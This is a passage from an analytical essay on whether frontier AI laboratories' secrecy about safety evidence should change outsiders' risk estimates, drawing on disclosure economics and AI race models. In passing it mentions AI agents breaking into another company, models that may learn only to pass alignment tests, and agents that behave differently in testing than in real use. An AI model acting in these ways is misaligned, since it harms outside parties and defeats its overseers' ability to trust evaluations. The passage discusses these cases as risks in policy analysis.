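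Even a single case, however, shows that a frontier laboratory's public report can omit evidence an informed reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's did, although the company earned the index's highest grade for sharing information. It is much less certain how far a reader who relied on the public report would misjudge the risk. The private evidence changed METR's view of the safeguards and of the speed of research, but METR still judged that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

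## What secrecy implies for the size of the risk

When a laboratory removes important evidence from a report, its secrecy can have three separate effects. It can give readers a reason to change their estimate of the risk, leave that estimate less certain, and make a catastrophe more or less likely. People who say the company must be hiding something terrible are arguing for a higher estimate, and they could be right even if the secrecy itself did no harm. Hiding the evidence could also speed up the race, even if all of it were reassuring.

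### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and the economist Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that a firm's silence can reveal what it wants to hide. Suppose five laboratories have tested their models for safety and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. If all five keep quiet, outsiders treat each as average, a 3. The laboratory with a 5 does better by publishing. The other four now average 2.5, so the laboratory with a 4 publishes too, followed by the 3 and then the 2. Only the laboratory with a 1 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score. Economists call this "unravelling", and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the argument as compelling and intuitive.

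In practice, many sellers stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, note that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law makes them. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, survey the reasons. The theorem assumes that publishing costs nothing, that everyone knows the firm has the information, and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. It also assumes that firms tell the truth, which requires strong laws against fraud, according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. Several of these assumptions do not hold for frontier laboratories.

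Publishing can do a laboratory serious harm if rivals learn from it. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the harm from publishing equals the loss of 30 points of reputation. A laboratory then gains by publishing only if it scores above 60. The silent ones average 30, so outsiders should think less of them but not assume the worst. If the harm exceeds 50 points, even a laboratory that scores 100 stays silent, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

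Outsiders may also doubt that the laboratory has run any safety tests. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, it was unclear in the meantime whether the company had done any safety testing. According to *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), the standard result in such cases is that only some of the firms with information disclose it. If outsiders think there is an even chance that a laboratory has run a test, and publishing is free, a laboratory that has run it does best to hide any score below about 41 and let people think it never ran the test. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, add a cost of publishing to this doubt and also find that managers reveal only sufficiently good news.

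Readers can be too trusting as well. Jin, Luca and Martin had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 hid it. Senders earned more by hiding a 2 because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

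Receivers learned to distrust silence fully only in a version of the experiment where they found out the true number after every round and players switched between the two roles. Giving players general statistics late in the game about how often senders disclosed was not enough. People who follow AI rarely find out what a silent laboratory was hiding, so many of them may trust silence too much. But the players had no prior opinion of the senders, and someone who already distrusts AI companies could easily distrust their silence too much.

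A laboratory may also stay silent because its audiences could react differently to the same news. News that AI had doubled the speed of its research might please investors and alarm legislators. Bond and colleagues found that risk-averse firms may prefer silence when they do not know what their audience wants, so a laboratory's silence need not mean that its news is bad.

### How far silence should change an estimate

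Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous laboratories stay silent about a certain test 80% of the time and safe ones 40% of the time. Among 1,000 laboratories, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would be silent. Of the 900 safe ones, 360 would be silent. The chance that a silent laboratory is dangerous is therefore 80 out of 440, or about 18%. Among those that publish, 20 out of 560 are dangerous, or about 4%.

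In general, if *p* is the chance before anyone considers the silence, and *a* and *b* are the chances that a dangerous and a safe laboratory stay silent, the new chance is:

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

What matters is the ratio of *a* to *b*. The table keeps the starting chance at 10%:

| Dangerous laboratories silent | Safe laboratories silent | Chance that a silent laboratory is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
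| 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 80% | 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% |

In the third row, both kinds of laboratory keep quiet equally often, perhaps to protect trade secrets, so outsiders learn nothing from the silence. A company's refusal to publish its training methods roughly fits this case, because a safe company would refuse too. So does much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, if the missing text described how to speed up AI research.

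A refusal to disclose is stronger evidence of danger when a safe laboratory would have little reason to refuse. If Anthropic also refused to show the assessment to the parliamentary committee in confidence, outsiders would have more reason to worry than after the first refusal, although fear of leaks could still explain the decision.

Silence is reassuring in the last row because dangerous laboratories find it harder to keep quiet. *No news is good news*, a model of firms that could face lawsuits, finds that investors reward silence when they expect any bad news to come out. If an AI agent breaks into another company, that company may report it, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The absence of such reports is therefore mildly reassuring about attacks on outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about failures inside a laboratory, where the only witnesses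 may be employees and the AI model.

Nobody has measured how often dangerous and safe laboratories stay silent, so the formula cannot give a real probability of catastrophe, but it does limit what people can plausibly claim. If dangerous laboratories are twice as likely as safe ones to be silent, silence raises a 1% risk to about 2%. For silence to raise it to 50%, dangerous laboratories would have to be 99 times as likely to be silent, which is hard to believe in an industry where nearly every company keeps secrets.

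### Why hidden evidence leaves every estimate less certain

Suppose the laboratory with a 10% chance of being dangerous runs a test and keeps the result secret, whatever it is. The test gives an alarming result for 90% of dangerous laboratories and 20% of safe ones. Someone who saw an alarming result would raise the estimate to 33%, and someone who saw a reassuring one would lower it to about 1.4%. An outsider who doesn't see the result has to keep the estimate at 10%.

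The outsider should not expect the worst just because the result is hidden. There is a 27% chance that it is alarming and a 73% chance that it is reassuring, and the two possible estimates, weighted by those chances, average exactly 10%. But the outsider should be ready to revise that 10%, because learning the result could more than triple it or cut it to a seventh. Secrecy therefore weakens both confident claims that AI research is safe and confident claims that it is about to kill everyone.

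For the same reason, a model has not been shown to be safe just because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Suppose a company announces that its model passed a safety test that safe models always pass. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a pass lowers a 10% chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. If it catches only 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. A reader who does not know what share of dangerous models the test catches cannot tell which figure to use. Publishing the method can therefore matter as much as publishing the result.

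How much a clean test record shows also depends on the number of runs. If an AI agent does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent test runs, its rate of dangerous behaviour could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% per run, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 safely. A company that ran such an agent a million times could see about 3,000 dangerous incidents. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which researchers increasingly doubt.

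Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks most public claims about loss of control are too general to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high biological risk, and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either.

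Complete openness would remove only part of this uncertainty. Cotra also points out that nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly become able to overpower humanity, which makes it hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the next few months.

### Do races become safer when rivals know more?

Secrecy changes what outsiders should believe, and it may also change what competitors do. Formal models of AI races give conflicting results on the direction of that second effect.

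Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations in their race between teams that trade safety for speed. Either no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, or each knows only its own capability, or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, where a higher *μ* means that skill matters more compared with recklessness:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
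|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 1, *μ* = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 4** | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind gains less from cutting corners. But it is unrealistic for companies that test their own models every day, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team also knows its rival's capability, strong teams take large risks too if they are closely matched. Knowing more about a rival is therefore usually more dangerous when skill matters a lot.

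Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption. In the older model the team with the highest score always wins, so two close rivals gain enormously from a slightly riskier choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, state 1 wins with probability:

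e^(*mk*₁) / [e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)]

A higher *m* makes small leads more decisive. In the main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. When *m* is lower, luck matters more and public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that discover a large gap compete less and states that discover a small gap have less to gain from recklessness.

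The paper illustrates the result with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, the Americans learned that they were narrowly behind and sped up. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

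These cases show that information can raise or lower risk, but they do not test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and launching a satellite did not endanger the whole world. Khrushchev was also lying, which is worse than silence because it can convince a rival of something false.

### When secrecy makes restraint harder

In both of those models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms adjust their speed continuously, so a firm can agree to go slowly because it expects to notice if its rival cheats. In one version, new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until the firm deploys them. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and the rival may never catch up.

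The effect depends on the hazard. If it is low, firms race even without secrecy, and if it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay. Secrecy matters in between. With the same invented profit rates and safety speed as before, and future profits discounted by 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can last:

| Annual hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay |
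|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 5.5% | About 6 months |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make selfish firms hold back. Frontier laboratories have sometimes used models internally for months before releasing them. That delay could be too long in the second row, but it makes no difference in the last three.

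In this version of the model, hidden AI systems pose no danger until the firm deploys them. Real hidden systems have already done harm, so the model may understate the harm from secrecy.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside each laboratory, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Each firm would need to know about its rival's progress but not its methods. A heavily redacted report might therefore be enough, even if it left scientists unable to check the evaluator's reasoning. Rivals learned from METR's November assessment roughly how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but not how it did so.

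Gan considers a much more radical kind of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about how to make models more capable. No laboratory can then get ahead of the others. Each laboratory's research also advances them all together, so each takes into account all the danger its own research adds. In Gan's main scenario, their average spending on capability research therefore falls as far as it would under a rule that binds them all.

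This result holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately. If they publish late, the one that made a discovery gets a head start, and part of the contest returns. If they keep some research private, they again have a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research without publishing their own. A single laboratory that published its best technique while the others kept theirs secret would therefore get little of the benefit, and might just help everyone go faster.

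### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from what competitors can do with information. In the two models where information can make a race more dangerous, each team's capability is fixed, so a team that learns its rival is close can change only how careful it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team can also detect a broken agreement and respond. Gan's laboratories choose their research share only once, as Armstrong's teams do with their safety level, but they publish their actual discoveries. This removes the gap between rivals, whereas in the other models rivals can only see the gap.

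AI laboratories release models every few months and watch one another closely, so their situation is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh assume than to a single choice. But if a laboratory believes that an intelligence explosion will soon settle the contest permanently, it may treat its next decision as the last one that matters. A small lead would then seem decisive, and news that a rival was close could be dangerous. Openness about capability is therefore more likely to help if laboratories adopt it early and have an agreement to protect.

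In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only if they think the hazard is high enough, so a firm that hides evidence of danger may leave its rival racing when the truth would have made it stop. Reassuring evidence could make the rival speed up, but that is less of a problem if the evidence is correct. A laboratory could publish its test results on how readily a model deceives people without explaining how to train a more capable one, so one can support openness about danger without accepting Gan's complete openness about capabilities.

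### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September 2026, many people were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' promises to slow down. Cotra thought this was premature because the companies had not made claims precise enough to verify. She instead wanted outside investigators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, producing evidence for or against them, and publishing as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves.

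She expects three benefits. Companies would learn more from one another. Their researchers already read rivals' papers and risk reports for practical ideas about monitoring and alignment training, but find too little detail. Scientists outside the companies, who would gain much less than employees from faster development, could help set safety standards. Readers could also tell rigorous evaluators from those too friendly to the companies they examined.

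Cotra says people have tried private exchange between companies, which might provide the first benefit without disclosing anything to the public, and found it very difficult for social and legal reasons. She works for METR, which would gain influence if companies accepted her proposal. But publication would also expose METR's mistakes, so an evaluator that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to ask for it.

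Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants companies to disclose new capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that society has more time to prepare. He told Transformer that companies now "both do the homework and grade the homework". If companies published their evidence, other people could check their assessments, even though the companies would still be assessing themselves.

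### The arguments for keeping secrets

Cotra accepts that companies will need to protect some intellectual property. Without any protection, a laboratory that spent heavily on a new monitoring method would be giving it to competitors for free. That could discourage such work, though companies also want monitoring to protect their own systems. The commercial case for secrecy is stronger for methods that make models more capable. There is also a safety reason to keep those methods secret, because publishing them could speed up every laboratory's progress.

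Theft and misuse are more serious concerns. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a dispute in July over open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a joint letter, 235 companies warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and argued that open ones let many more people find and fix faults. Anthropic did not sign. It replied by warning about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States and people using models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

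Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Anthropic's reasons for caution mostly concern releasing a working model, and they are much weaker reasons to withhold safety test results, unless those results explain how to make a weapon or get past a safeguard. For example, a company could report how often its monitoring failed without explaining how to cause the failures.

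Compulsory publication could also discourage honest testing. Suppose the laboratory with the 10% chance of being dangerous had to publish its test result. The public's estimate would rise to 33% or fall to 1.4%, but would still average 10%, so the laboratory would have paid for the test without improving its expected reputation. It would have more to gain from testing if it could hide bad results and nobody knew whether it had run the test. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 theory in which sellers avoid learning about their own products so that nobody can later demand the information.

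A law that required laboratories to publish results only from the tests they chose to run would reward those that ran the fewest. Laboratories would still test for faults that could cost them money or endanger their own systems, but they might avoid the tests most likely to embarrass them. The natural remedy is to require the tests as well as the publication of their results.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

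A laboratory could show a regulator everything and the public only part of it. This would protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details away from attackers. Laboratories might also be more candid, since Bond and colleagues found that firms disclose less under rules that require all disclosure to be public. The European Union and California already collect some information this way.

The public could then use the regulator's silence as evidence, but only if the regulator would warn them of danger. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 10%, and that a regulator wrongly raises the alarm about 5% of safe laboratories. If it would warn the public about 90% of dangerous ones, its silence lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would warn about only 20% of them, because it lacks expertise or does not want to embarrass an important company, its silence lowers the chance only to about 9%. Outsiders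 who cannot see the evidence also have trouble telling which kind of regulator they have.

Confidential reports would also fail to provide much of what Cotra wants from publication. Other laboratories could not copy a safeguard that worked, and independent scientists could not point out that a test was too weak. The reports would not help rivals keep to an agreement to slow down unless the regulator told each of them how far the others had got.

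A regulator could publish some of this without revealing trade secrets, including which laboratories had passed an agreed level of capability, how it had tested them, and what kinds of evidence it had withheld. Less detail may persuade more companies to be tested. *Certification Design with Common Values* finds that a regulator who wants the market to learn as much as possible should prefer a less precise test, because more sellers will then agree to take it. This result concerns ordinary goods, and a vague certificate could be dangerous if it hid the difference between a small risk of catastrophe and a large one.

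A government that regulates a laboratory and receives its confidential risk report may also want the laboratory's best model for its armed forces. If the government ignored a danger to get the model sooner, citizens would have no way to find out, because they could not see the report.
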